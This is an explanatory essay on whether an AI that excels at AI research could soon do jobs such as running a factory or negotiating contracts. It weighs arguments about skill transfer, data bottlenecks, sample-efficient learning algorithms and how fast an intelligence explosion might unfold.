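# Whether an AI that excels at AI research could do any other task, and how long gathering the data would take

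## The question and the terms it needs

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is all the work that goes into making more capable AI models, from choosing experiments and writing code to acquiring data. AI systems already do much of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, a leading developer, AI systems write more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that the share of R&D work they lead rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. An AI system leads a task, in this count, if it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Many forecasters expect the trend to end in a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that matches the best people in the field at every part of the work, is faster than they are, and costs so little that a company can run many copies.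 They disagree about how much else such a system could do, and how soon.

Suppose a company has built an AI that excels at AI research and gives it a job outside that field, such as running a factory or negotiating a supply contract. It may succeed straight away, or it may fail at first and succeed a week later, once it has trained a version of itself for the job. Or it may need years of practice on factory floors and in negotiations, because nobody recorded most of what a good plant manager or negotiator does. Negotiating the contract also has a long feedback time, which is the wait between an action and finding out whether it worked. For example, a flaw in a clause about late deliveries can go unnoticed until a supplier delivers late.

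*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about cases like this. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI R&D would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought R&D skill would fall far short without costly work to gather data and adapt the system to each new domain. The dispute is mostly about timing. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, one side thinks AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own improvement, while the other thinks the necessary steps might take five years, 20, or longer. The longer the lag, the more time governments and workers would have to respond. The answer also affects economic forecasts and whether it makes sense for safety policies to treat automated AI R&D as a warning line.

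### How a model gets a skill today

The models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training a network means changing its weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers give the network an enormous amount of data, much of it text from the internet, and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which can convincingly continue a text about factories but has had no practice at running one.

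Developers then fine-tune the base model on demonstrations, which are examples of a job done well. The safety report's example is a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. For a plant manager, the equivalent might be a record of what good managers decided and the information they had at the time. This kind of fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate, so it works where someone can provide demonstrations.

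Reinforcement learning (RL) relies on trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An RL environment is a practice task that is scored automatically. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and startups that build environments, give two typical examples. One is a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests. The other is an imitation of Excel in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make.

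The difficulty of a task has to suit the model. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores don't show which approach is better. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start. A model that cannot do any of a job therefore has trouble learning it by trial and error alone. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on this kind of training, recommends starting with demonstrations and then giving partial credit if the score stays at zero. Verma also distinguishes graders that are programs, such as a software test, from graders that are models trained on people's preferences. No software test exists for a good supply contract, so the score would have to come from a model of what people think a good contract looks like, or from how the contract turns out.

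A model can also learn without any training, from whatever its user puts in its context, which is the material in front of it while it works. That could be the plant's manuals or last month's shift logs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this learning happens at the time of use and changes none of the weights. It is quick, but how much a model can learn this way is an open question. *CL-bench* (2026) gave models 1,899 tasks that required new knowledge from supplied documents, and the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. GPT-5.1 is now well behind the leaders, so this result is weak evidence about current models. What a model learns from its context also tends to be lost when the context is gone. Continual learning is learning that goes on while the system is in use, as when an employee gets better at a job by doing it. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems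 had no way to accumulate skills over time as people do.

In this discussion, "AI" can mean either a trained model or a learning algorithm. A trained model is the finished network, with the skills it gained in training. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a trained model, and developers can reuse it on new kinds of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for learning board games. A network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, but the same algorithm, run afresh on Go, produces a network that masters that game.

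### What AI research consists of

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted the answers into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Toner and colleagues divide the work by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results, decide which ideas get computing power, and design evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Research engineers write and debug code, watch over experiments so that they don't crash, collect or generate datasets, and build simulated environments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, count making datasets as part of designing an experiment. So AI R&D includes acquiring data and building tests as well as research and engineering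 in the ordinary sense.

AI has not automated all of these equally. Owen's interviewees all expected AI to take over coding and debugging well before it took over creating hypotheses or analysing results. Two years later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judged in *Automating AI Research* that AI could automate vast swathes of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it was not yet clear how much of the research it could do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of work by seniority among the company's staff. Juniors fix a broken export button, more experienced people get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Much of what the more senior work requires is research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and at interpreting their results.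 A superhuman AI researcher has this skill by definition. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still set the general direction at the leading companies today and make the consequential decisions about what goes ahead.

For the factory, data acquisition and evaluation may matter more than taste. Training a model to manage a plant requires data and a way to tell whether the model is improving, and even great skill at designing neural networks doesn't directly provide either.

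The answer also depends on which activities count as AI research. Toner and colleagues include designing and manufacturing better hardware, so an AI that excelled at all of AI R&D by their definition could already run at least one kind of factory. Owen excludes chip design. Most definitions also exclude raising money, hiring and managing office space, though an AI company needs to do all three. The more of these activities a definition includes, the closer "excels at AI research" comes to meaning "excels at everything", and some people think excellent research requires broad ability anyway. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI software, with little growth in hardware. Forecasts of one use a narrow definition of AI research, since it wouldn't require running a chip plant.

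### Three readings of the claim

"An AI that excels at AI research could do any other task" is at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

On the *transfer reading*, the researcher already has the other skills and can handle the factory with its existing weights. Transfer (or generalisation) is the degree to which skill learned on some tasks improves performance on different ones, and this reading requires a great deal of it. One could test the reading by giving models work that their developers never trained them for and checking whether their scores on it rise along with their research skill. That condition is hard to meet because companies train models on many kinds of work at once. A new model that is better at both machine learning and bookkeeping may simply have had more practice at both.

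On the *training reading*, the researcher might be hopeless in a factory, as long as it could quickly make a model that isn't. It would do for factory work what AI companies now do for coding: collect demonstrations, build environments and graders, train, test, and repeat. (AlphaZero's designers did not have to play Go at its level.) The obvious experiment is to give an AI system a base model and a target skill, then compare the result with what human teams achieve. PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Clark describes, does roughly this. AI agents fine-tune small open models to raise their scores on set tests, and the results are compared with the versions that human researchers at the models' own developers produced. But the agents are given the tests. I know of no reason to expect that a trustworthy test for plant management already exists, so the evidence would also have to include cases in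 which the system works out for itself what good performance is and finds its own data.

In the *learning-algorithm reading*, the researcher invents a better procedure for learning, and an AI that runs it picks up factory work on the job, as a new manager would. The AI would need high sample efficiency, meaning that it takes little data or practice to reach a given level of skill. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in something like 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than the self-driving company Waymo needed for its cars. Evidence for this reading would be a series of new algorithms that need less and less data on tasks unlike the ones their inventors developed them on, including some physical tasks. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI R&D becomes more automated, and tracking how well training in simulation carries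 over to the real world.

Evidence against one reading can leave another unaffected. For example, a chess network's poor play at Go is evidence against transfer between the two games, but it has no bearing on whether AlphaZero's algorithm can learn Go. The readings also imply different waits. If skills transfer, there is no wait. If the researcher has to train a model for each job, the wait is the time needed to get the data and run the training. A better learning algorithm could reduce the practice needed, but in many fields even top experts have to proceed by trial and error, using the result of one experiment to design the next. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation, and where it applies, even a fast learner has to wait for each trial to finish.

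### Quantity, quality and coverage

Both the training reading and the learning-algorithm reading require data about the new job. Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage.

Data quantity is how much data the developer has of a kind it already holds. A company that has coding environments but wants more at the same level of difficulty lacks quantity. Data quality is how well the data demonstrates a skill that it already shows. An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem is better training material than a muddled one. Data coverage is whether the data shows the skill at all. Forethought gives the example of a financial model in Excel. A developer may have many finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one, and more finished spreadsheets would not provide that record.

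Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a related distinction between writing about a task and a record of the steps taken to perform it. Code is unusual because the text is the work. Negotiation has textbooks, memoirs and signed contracts, but the offers and concessions that led to those contracts mostly went unrecorded.

Developers can make up for some shortages with synthetic data, which is generated by AI systems or simulations rather than recorded from people or the world. Synthetic data can add quantity. One employee of a leading AI company told Toner and colleagues' workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new RL environments, far more than he could have built himself. Its coverage is harder to judge, because a simulated factory is useful for practice only to the extent that it behaves like a real one, and people disagree about how closely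 an AI company could match a real factory without extensive data from real factories.

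## The view that excellent research already requires general ability

There may be little or no wait if building an excellent AI researcher requires first building something close to a general intelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended this view in a long exchange with Steve Newman in the comments on Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Newman, who later worked with Toner and colleagues on their workshop report, thought the pace was too fast in AI 2027, a forecast published that April in which AI systems take over AI research and soon afterwards surpass people at everything else.

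### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt wrote that a superhuman AI researcher has to be "better than humans at basically everything except vision". He then softened this a little, saying that the AI will probably need to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision, and to beat them at the core of AI R&D.

He argues that to match the best human researchers, an AI probably has to match people at most basic cognitive tasks, including learning from few examples. An AI with that ability could learn arbitrary things quickly. It might know nothing about factories on its first day and still become a good plant manager, much as a capable new hire does.

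Greenblatt therefore expected full automation to arrive almost everywhere at about the same time, except for vision and physical tasks. He expected the superhuman AI researcher to appear together with a "superhuman blind remote worker", which could do any job that people can do on a computer without seeing. He also excluded niche expertise that people acquire through a lot of interaction with other people or the physical world. These exceptions cover much of the factory job. A remote worker could negotiate the supply contract by email, but managing the plant requires seeing the machines and learning from the people who run them.

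Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave two related reasons in the same discussion. Excelling at long projects in varied situations seems to require planning and persistence skills that would transfer to other fields, and an AI that needs less data than people do could learn whatever else it lacked. When a commenter called this step under-argued, Lifland agreed that he and his co-authors hadn't justified it thoroughly in the forecast and said they hadn't got around to it.

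He also argued that a company that manages to automate months-long software projects has probably overcome some of the difficulty of training AI for vaguer work elsewhere. A program can grade a short coding task, but a project that takes an engineer months offers few intermediate results to check, and its goals are often vague. His argument is a decent reason to expect the training methods to work for other tasks. But the company has years of records of its own software projects to apply those methods to, and it has nothing comparable for negotiations.

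Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, share Greenblatt's premise that research takes broad ability and conclude that most other jobs will be automated first. They went through 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that just six require only abstract reasoning. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples, operating equipment and directing studies. By the time an AI can do all that, they argue, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine work. Their example fits AI research less well, because AI researchers do nearly everything on a computer, so theirs could be one of the first kinds of research to be automated.

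### The slowest part of the process

Newman's first objection was that building better models involves work far from what someone with a machine learning PhD does. He expected fields such as business planning and legal analysis to each need their own ways of generating data and judging outputs, probably with help from experts. If nobody can tell good output from bad in a field, progress in other fields won't help much there.

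Nobody had listed all the work involved at the time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) later made a first attempt, listing more than 60 tasks in six categories, including maintaining large computing clusters and running the systems that serve models to the public. Greenblatt doubted that the breadth of the work mattered much. He thought that, outside machine learning and software, expertise that can't be learned quickly on the job is almost never important for building more capable AI, except perhaps for getting data from people.

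Newman's second objection relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share *u* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *s* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*) / *s*)

Newman imagined 200 activities in AI R&D, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, with AI vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little or no help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so *u* is at least 0.01. If *u* is 0.01 and AI does everything else 100 times faster, the whole process goes about 50 times faster. If AI does everything else 1,000 times faster, the whole process goes about 91 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the gain could not exceed 100 (1 / 0.01). If the 10 activities were of average size, they would make up 5% of the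 work and limit the gain to 20. AI 2027 assumed speed-ups that eventually passed 1,000.

Greenblatt replied that the AIs in question would also run about 30 times faster than people. Even if they were only as good as people at the last 10 activities, they would do that 1% of the work in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit on the overall gain from 100 to 3,000. With everything else 1,000 times faster, the overall gain would be about 750. Newman answered that speed doesn't help where an AI is incompetent. If AIs choose experiments poorly, many very fast ones might not achieve much. Greenblatt pointed out that such AIs wouldn't, by definition, be superhuman researchers.

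Newman conceded the point. In a follow-up post he explained that he had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean superhuman at the things people with that job title do. Under the broader definition, he no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress once such an AI existed. But he thought he might have to lengthen his estimate of the time needed to reach it, because people would have to create something close to superhuman at everything without a superhuman AI researcher to help them. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, though he admitted he had no strong evidence against them.

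Newman may have conceded slightly too much about factories. Greenblatt's reply applies only to activities whose pace depends on the worker, and he excluded those "bottlenecked on the environment". An AI that thinks 30 times faster can't make a supplier deliver 30 times sooner. In AI R&D, the obvious example is collecting data from the world. Of the forecast's two defenders, Lifland wanted to treat data collection separately, and Greenblatt made an exception for getting data from people, though he doubted that developers would need it in the end. If the 1% of the work that doesn't speed up consists of waiting for data from factories, the overall speedup is still limited to 100 times.

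### Whether a researcher must write well to train a good writer

Newman also asked whether a superhuman AI researcher would have to be superhuman at creative writing to improve the writing of future models. If so, by the same reasoning it should need superhuman vision to improve their vision, but Greenblatt had made an exception for vision. If not, creative writing is one more thing the researcher might be bad at, and the same argument applies to almost any other field.

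Greenblatt answered that human researchers don't have to be superhuman writers to improve how models write, and that there are many ways to improve a model's vision without an AI that sees better than people do. He granted that the data might have to come from somewhere. For creative writing, he thought the vast amount of text already on the internet would be enough, even for a researcher who didn't understand the craft well.

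He is probably right that a researcher can train a skill it lacks. But that supports the training reading, not his original argument that the researcher itself would have to be good at almost everything. The researcher would also still need a way to tell good writing from bad. A human researcher who can't judge prose can ask readers which of two stories they prefer. An AI could do the same, or train a grader on readers' choices, but then it would again be collecting data from people. Greenblatt acknowledged in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode in August 2026 that it may be hard to build an automatic test of whether people find an essay really good. He expected developers to partly succeed anyway, and to supplement the test with training on how people respond in the real world.

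Creative writing is also an unusually favourable example because so much finished writing is available to train on. An AI researcher that used existing text to train a model to write superb novels could still lack the data to train one to manage a factory.

### What counts as an AI researcher

Much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Newman came from the definition of excellence at AI research. If it includes whatever it takes to make models better at law or business, then almost by definition a superhuman AI researcher could soon do nearly any other job, and the interesting question is how long it will take to build one. If it includes only superb coding skill and research taste, whether such an AI could also run a factory is an empirical question.

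The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since separated research ability from general ability. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a superhuman AI researcher can automate all of a company's coding and has research taste equal to that of the top human researcher. A separate milestone requires an AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group calls its method of estimating general ability from research ability "very rough".

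Greenblatt uses a similar milestone for general ability in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*. He later clarified that he means an AI that employers would strictly prefer to any human expert, setting aside narrow, job-specific experience in fields such as mechanical engineering. That exclusion leaves out much of what is in dispute about factories.

His 2026 forecast also leaves a gap between automating AI research and automating other work. He told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that he expected full automation of AI R&D around 2030 or 2031. If that happened, he would expect an AI that could learn any job and beat every human at it, probably within a year. A year is longer than "basically the same time", but he hasn't necessarily changed his mind, because this milestone is more demanding than the blind remote worker.

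Greenblatt's reasons for expecting AI R&D to be automated early make it harder to infer general ability from research ability. Companies are trying especially hard to make models good at AI R&D. Results are fairly easy to check, since a program can measure whether a change lets a small model train faster, and improvements tend to add up. He also considers machine learning a shallow field compared with mathematics, with important ideas that take little time to explain. The more these reasons hold, the less excellence at AI research shows about an AI's other abilities. Similarly, an employer learns little about an applicant's general ability from a high score on a test the applicant has practised thousands of times. Greenblatt responds that today's models don't seem like narrow savants and that he expects the skills to transfer. He may well be right, but he needs evidence of transfer, because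 the demands of research alone no longer show that an AI has general ability.

Patel was sceptical that intelligence can replace experience. He said a very smart graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt asked how much time the graduate had had to learn. He thinks most fields are shallow enough that a strong generalist could do a pretty good job after some time training, talking to people and practising. Both think some practice is necessary, but they disagree about how much.

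### Fast copies that learn slowly

Greenblatt's original argument depends on the AI researcher learning quickly, but he added a qualification that weakens the conclusion. The AI only has to learn about as well as people do when its "structural advantages" are included. It can run fast, in many copies, and with more knowledge of the literature than any person has. An AI might therefore equal the best human researchers while needing far more practice than they do.

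Another commenter on Newman's post said an AI could get better at choosing experiments by observing many more of them, learning more from each one, or making up for weak taste by reasoning at great length. Only learning more from each experiment requires unusual sample efficiency. The commenter added that an AI might also learn a lot from a company's research logs or from interviews with its researchers. Toner and colleagues point out that leading AI companies are much better placed to collect data about their own research than about other sectors.

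Greenblatt's description of how current models learn a large codebase fits this pattern. He says that after an hour, a model may understand the code about as well as a person does after a few weeks, but its understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. That level has been rising with each generation of models, and he expects it to keep rising.

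Some research decisions do seem to require learning from very few examples. Greenblatt thinks the hardest part of AI R&D to train for is making decisions about the largest experiments, because a company gets only a few tries at them. An AI that made those decisions as well as the best people might have to learn quickly in the sense his argument requires. But it might instead have learned by practising on thousands of small training runs that resemble the large ones, and he expects developers to rely heavily on such practice.

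An AI that learns slowly can still do well in research because much of the practice takes place on computers. As an invented example, suppose a person learns to run a plant in 200 shifts and an AI needs 30 times as many. At a plant that runs three shifts a day, 6,000 shifts take about five and a half years, however fast the AI thinks. Copies of the AI at 30 plants could complete the same number in a little over two months, if 30 owners let them practise and what they learned at one plant applied at the others.

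## The view that a strong AI researcher could train itself for any task

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, expects the first AIs that match human researchers to learn slowly, but he thinks they would soon lead to AI that can do most other jobs. His September 2026 Forethought report on data bottlenecks makes a detailed case for the learning-algorithm reading. He defended the same view in Forethought's November 2026 podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, against the worry that AI might excel in the lab but not in the real world.

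### How the argument works

Davidson expects three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up their models until a company could make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. He thinks a lack of data could delay this phase significantly, partly because little existing data demonstrates research taste. The second phase is a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre. In the third, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy.

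Davidson expects that at the start of the explosion, AI will need far more data than a person to learn something new. It would compensate with speed, knowledge and many copies, while people kept doing the parts of research that have little training data. So his argument doesn't rely on Greenblatt's premise that excellent research requires broad ability.

He also grants that the model produced by the explosion might be hopeless in a factory. Its developers would have trained it on AI R&D, related fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and general skills such as using a computer. With today's learning algorithms, they might need millions of trajectories (step-by-step records of someone doing a job) for each job they wanted to automate, and collecting these could take years or decades.

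But by then the AI researchers would have spent the whole explosion looking for better learning algorithms. If they found one that learns from as little data as people do, a company would need only about as much on plant management as a trainee manager sees, and the data could be just as messy. Davidson thinks companies could gather it in a few months.

One objection is that the researchers would have developed their algorithm on computer tasks, so it might not work on others. Davidson replies that learning algorithms generalise well, even though trained networks generalise badly. He expects an algorithm to work in very different fields unless it looks highly specialised to one. He supports this with examples from board games, neural network design and human evolution.

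### AlphaZero, the Transformer and the human brain

AlphaZero shows that a single learning procedure can produce largely unrelated skills, but chess and Go are very similar learning problems. Both have exact rules, a board that both players can see and a clear result, and a computer can easily play millions of games against itself. The news publication Transformer notes that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, and contrasts this with a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Developers took a similar path with cars, but it has taken decades because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning. Managing a plant is more like driving in this respect. The comparison with cars is a little unfair to Davidson, though, because nobody had an algorithm that could learn to drive from as little practice as a teenager needs.

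The Transformer architecture is the neural network design behind today's language models. Its inventors developed it for text, but it later worked for images, audio and robot control too. Those fields differ far more than chess and Go do, so I think it is the better example. However, an architecture is only part of a learning algorithm. For each field, developers also had to choose what to train the network to predict or achieve, and they needed a lot of data.

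AlphaZero and the Transformer are general, but both need huge amounts of data or practice. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm that is both general and sample-efficient, and his only example is the human brain.

Davidson points out that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet people can use it to master string theory. His description of human learning as a learning algorithm fits a comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, even though evolution is itself a kind of training. In that comparison, the genome corresponds to the code for training an AI system, a lifetime of learning to the training, and the adult to the trained model, while engineers take the place of evolution.

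But evolution tested brains in the real world, against weather, injury, prey and other people, over an immense number of lifetimes. AI companies would do most of their testing on computers. Davidson's algorithm would also have to move from abstract symbols to the physical and social world, the reverse of what people did. Human success at string theory is therefore only weak evidence that the algorithm could make that move.

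Davidson thinks AI companies are in a far stronger position than evolution. Companies would aim for algorithms that transfer, test how well they do, and try again, whereas evolution did not select for the ability to do abstract mathematics. I think this is a real advantage, but only if companies have suitable tasks for measuring transfer.

All three examples are also successes, and Davidson doesn't count the failures. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for years but never became the standard design for text. He could answer that they look specialised to images, but the Transformer must have looked specialised to language when it was new, so it is hard to know in advance which algorithms his rule covers. The human example has a similar problem. Davidson is struck that human learning transfers to all modern economic tasks, but people created those jobs, and only work that someone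 could learn could become a job.

The missing failures weaken the claim that learning algorithms usually transfer. They matter less to the conclusion, because a company needs only one algorithm that transfers and can discard any number that don't, as long as it can tell which ones transfer.

### How to find an algorithm that transfers

Davidson proposes developing a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones and a few real-world tasks, and repeating this until it transfers well. For instance, researchers might develop it on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a convoluted government IT system. He considers success across such large gaps strong evidence that the algorithm would also transfer to real-world work.

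A small version of this already exists. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team had a computer discover a rule for reinforcement learning. Many agents played video games while a separate network determined how each agent should change in response to its experience. The team adjusted that network so that agents following its rule scored higher. Lehman (2025) notes in a commentary that human programmers had mostly designed such algorithms before.

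A summary of the results, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that the rule beat earlier hand-designed ones on Atari games and also worked on benchmarks that were not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. A rule discovered with a more varied set of environments did better still. This is good evidence for Davidson's claim that a machine can find a learning algorithm that transfers. But the transfer was from games to other games, and the benefit of variety supports the critics who say that an algorithm is only as general as the problems its designers had.

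Researchers also cannot assume that such transfer will happen. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several ways of producing learning algorithms automatically, and it measures how well the algorithms perform in new environments separately from how well they perform in the kind used to produce them. A company following Davidson's method would need the same separation, because if it kept revising an algorithm until the algorithm passed the tests, the test tasks would in effect become part of the training. It could avoid this by holding back some tasks for a final check.

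The features that digital tasks share are a harder problem. A program can usually restart these tasks, record everything that happens, and score the result within minutes. An algorithm might come to depend on these features and pass every digital test, then fail in a factory, where a manager can't go back and redo last month's work. Developers could build tasks with delays, missing information and no second chances. Davidson expects AIs to create virtual tasks that closely resemble real ones, using information from the internet, paid experts and companies that use AI. The AIs would still have to know which features of the real job matter.

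Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell which of two continual learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. I find this convincing for a data centre with no access to the outside world. But Davidson assumes that companies would have some real tasks to test on, and testing a learning algorithm requires far fewer jobs than automating the economy does. If an algorithm would fail at a quarter of all jobs, the probability that it would succeed at 20 jobs picked at random is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. So 20 successful trials would be strong evidence that it works for most jobs.

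The 20 jobs would have to be a fair sample, including some with long feedback times. If problems with a supply contract take a year to appear, a trial of contract negotiation takes at least a year, and a revised algorithm might need a new trial. Companies would be tempted to test on quick jobs, which are most like the tasks they used to develop the algorithm.

### Four routes to human-level sample efficiency

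Even a perfect test helps only if there is something good to find. Davidson names four ways AI might come to learn from as little data as people do, and expects some combination of them to work.

One way to learn from less data is to improve the algorithms that train a network from scratch. Today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes, and Davidson takes people as proof that an algorithm can learn from far less. But he is unsure that training from scratch will catch up, because it is unclear how much its sample efficiency has improved.

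Davidson is more optimistic about in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material in its context. He thinks this is already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch. He expects that a model would need "neuralese" to learn a whole job this way, storing and building on its thoughts as numbers instead of words. This route blurs the distinction on which his argument rests, because the learning algorithm would be in the weights and so would be a product of training, and he concedes that trained networks generalise badly. In a footnote, he calls this route an in-between case and suggests it may require changes as large as the Transformer.

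Synthetic data could also reduce how much real data a job requires. A company might record a few weeks at a plant and have an AI generate many variations for practice. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Like Davidson, they hope for better learning algorithms, but they want these to learn from the real world, and they have founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

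If all of this fails, AI companies could search for a new paradigm, with many AI researchers trying different approaches at once. Reed told Transformer that an automated researcher would probably be worse at finding new paradigms.

Four routes make the conclusion more robust, since one success might be enough. But the routes aren't independent, because companies would judge the results of all four largely on digital tasks. If those tasks don't reflect what matters in a factory, they could mislead the researchers about every route.

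### Two slowdowns during the explosion

Davidson accepts that data problems, including one he calls the paradigm tax, would slow down the explosion itself. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. When AI systems invent something equally important, no such material will exist. They could add their own papers to the next model's training data, but a model that needs many examples to learn wouldn't get much from a handful of papers. They would have to generate many varied examples, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data. AI might even overtake human researchers on existing techniques and then fall behind them again on its own inventions.

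The other slowdown comes from data quality. Companies can currently improve their data by getting it from experts. According to reports that Forethought cites, OpenAI's Project Mercury paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the experts, it has nobody to copy and must make better examples itself. It could do this by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training its successor on the result. Davidson thinks this is harder but feasible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Experts already build RL environments around some tasks where they can check an answer but can't find one themselves.

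He would be surprised if these slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but he uses an example to explain why progress would still accelerate. Suppose AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a data problem makes each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step still takes only a quarter as long as the first.

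Progress still accelerates in the example because both steps get longer by the same factor. If the first step took 50% longer and the second took eight times as long, they would take six and eight months, and progress would no longer accelerate. That could happen if later inventions were much harder to check. Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear instead, once AI can learn a new technique from very little material.

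I'm less sure about data quality. Davidson acknowledges that much of what forecasters measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, forecasts that extrapolate that progress, including his own, may be too aggressive. But he also notes that data in many areas has been approaching expert quality for some time, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments to isolate the role of data in software gains, which would help settle this.

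One reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a more basic difficulty, which is that research taste has to keep up with a moving field, and that may itself require learning from few examples. If so, the explosion might not start until AI was already about as sample-efficient as people, in which case it couldn't be the cause of that efficiency. Davidson's report partly anticipates this. He thinks AI researchers could get by in areas with little data through constant checking and very long reasoning, though those areas would slow progress considerably. For his argument to work, they would have to keep this up until they found a better learning algorithm.

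A lack of computing power might also prevent an intelligence explosion. Some improvements help little in small experiments but a lot in big training runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might miss them. In September, Davidson thought this could very plausibly block an explosion. By late November, he had concluded that the slowdown would probably be small, given his guess at how AI companies measure progress (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). He had also become moderately more confident of an explosion that month, because an assessment by the evaluation group METR had shown AI speeding up AI R&D much more than he had expected (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

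### Whether other jobs lag because nobody has tried

Davidson's argument depends on a learning algorithm that doesn't exist yet. In 2025, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka gave a simpler reason to expect AI to automate other jobs quickly after AI R&D. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, he argues that every company seriously trying to lead the field is concentrating on automating AI R&D, and that until this stops being worthwhile, they have little reason to automate anything else, except to earn or raise money.

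If he is right, slow progress in automating AI research reflects real difficulty, because companies constantly work on it. In other fields, it may only mean that nobody has tried hard. Paleka therefore expects the automation of AI research to be fairly steady, and the automation of jobs such as teaching or writing fiction to be more abrupt. He anticipates a year or two in which publicly available models are much worse at tasks unrelated to AI R&D than they could be, because the best people are working on something else.

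Neglect probably explains part of the lag, but it can't explain all of it, because developers have worked on self-driving cars for decades. Paleka's exception for earning money could also be large. If, as Epoch AI argues, most of AI's value will come from automating work broadly, companies already have a strong commercial reason to try other jobs, as one of them has with Project Mercury.

Paleka's own account of AI's history also makes the abrupt change harder to explain. He says that between about 2019 and 2023, training on broad internet data improved models at everything, whether or not their developers intended it. Since then, developers have had to choose the skills they want and carefully source data and RL environments for them. He expects RL to generalise somewhat further at some point, but doubts there will be another across-the-board improvement on that scale, because the remaining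 skills are more specialised and less related. If he is right, someone still has to train models for each of those skills. Automated AI researchers could take over a lot of that work, but they would still need suitable data and environments.

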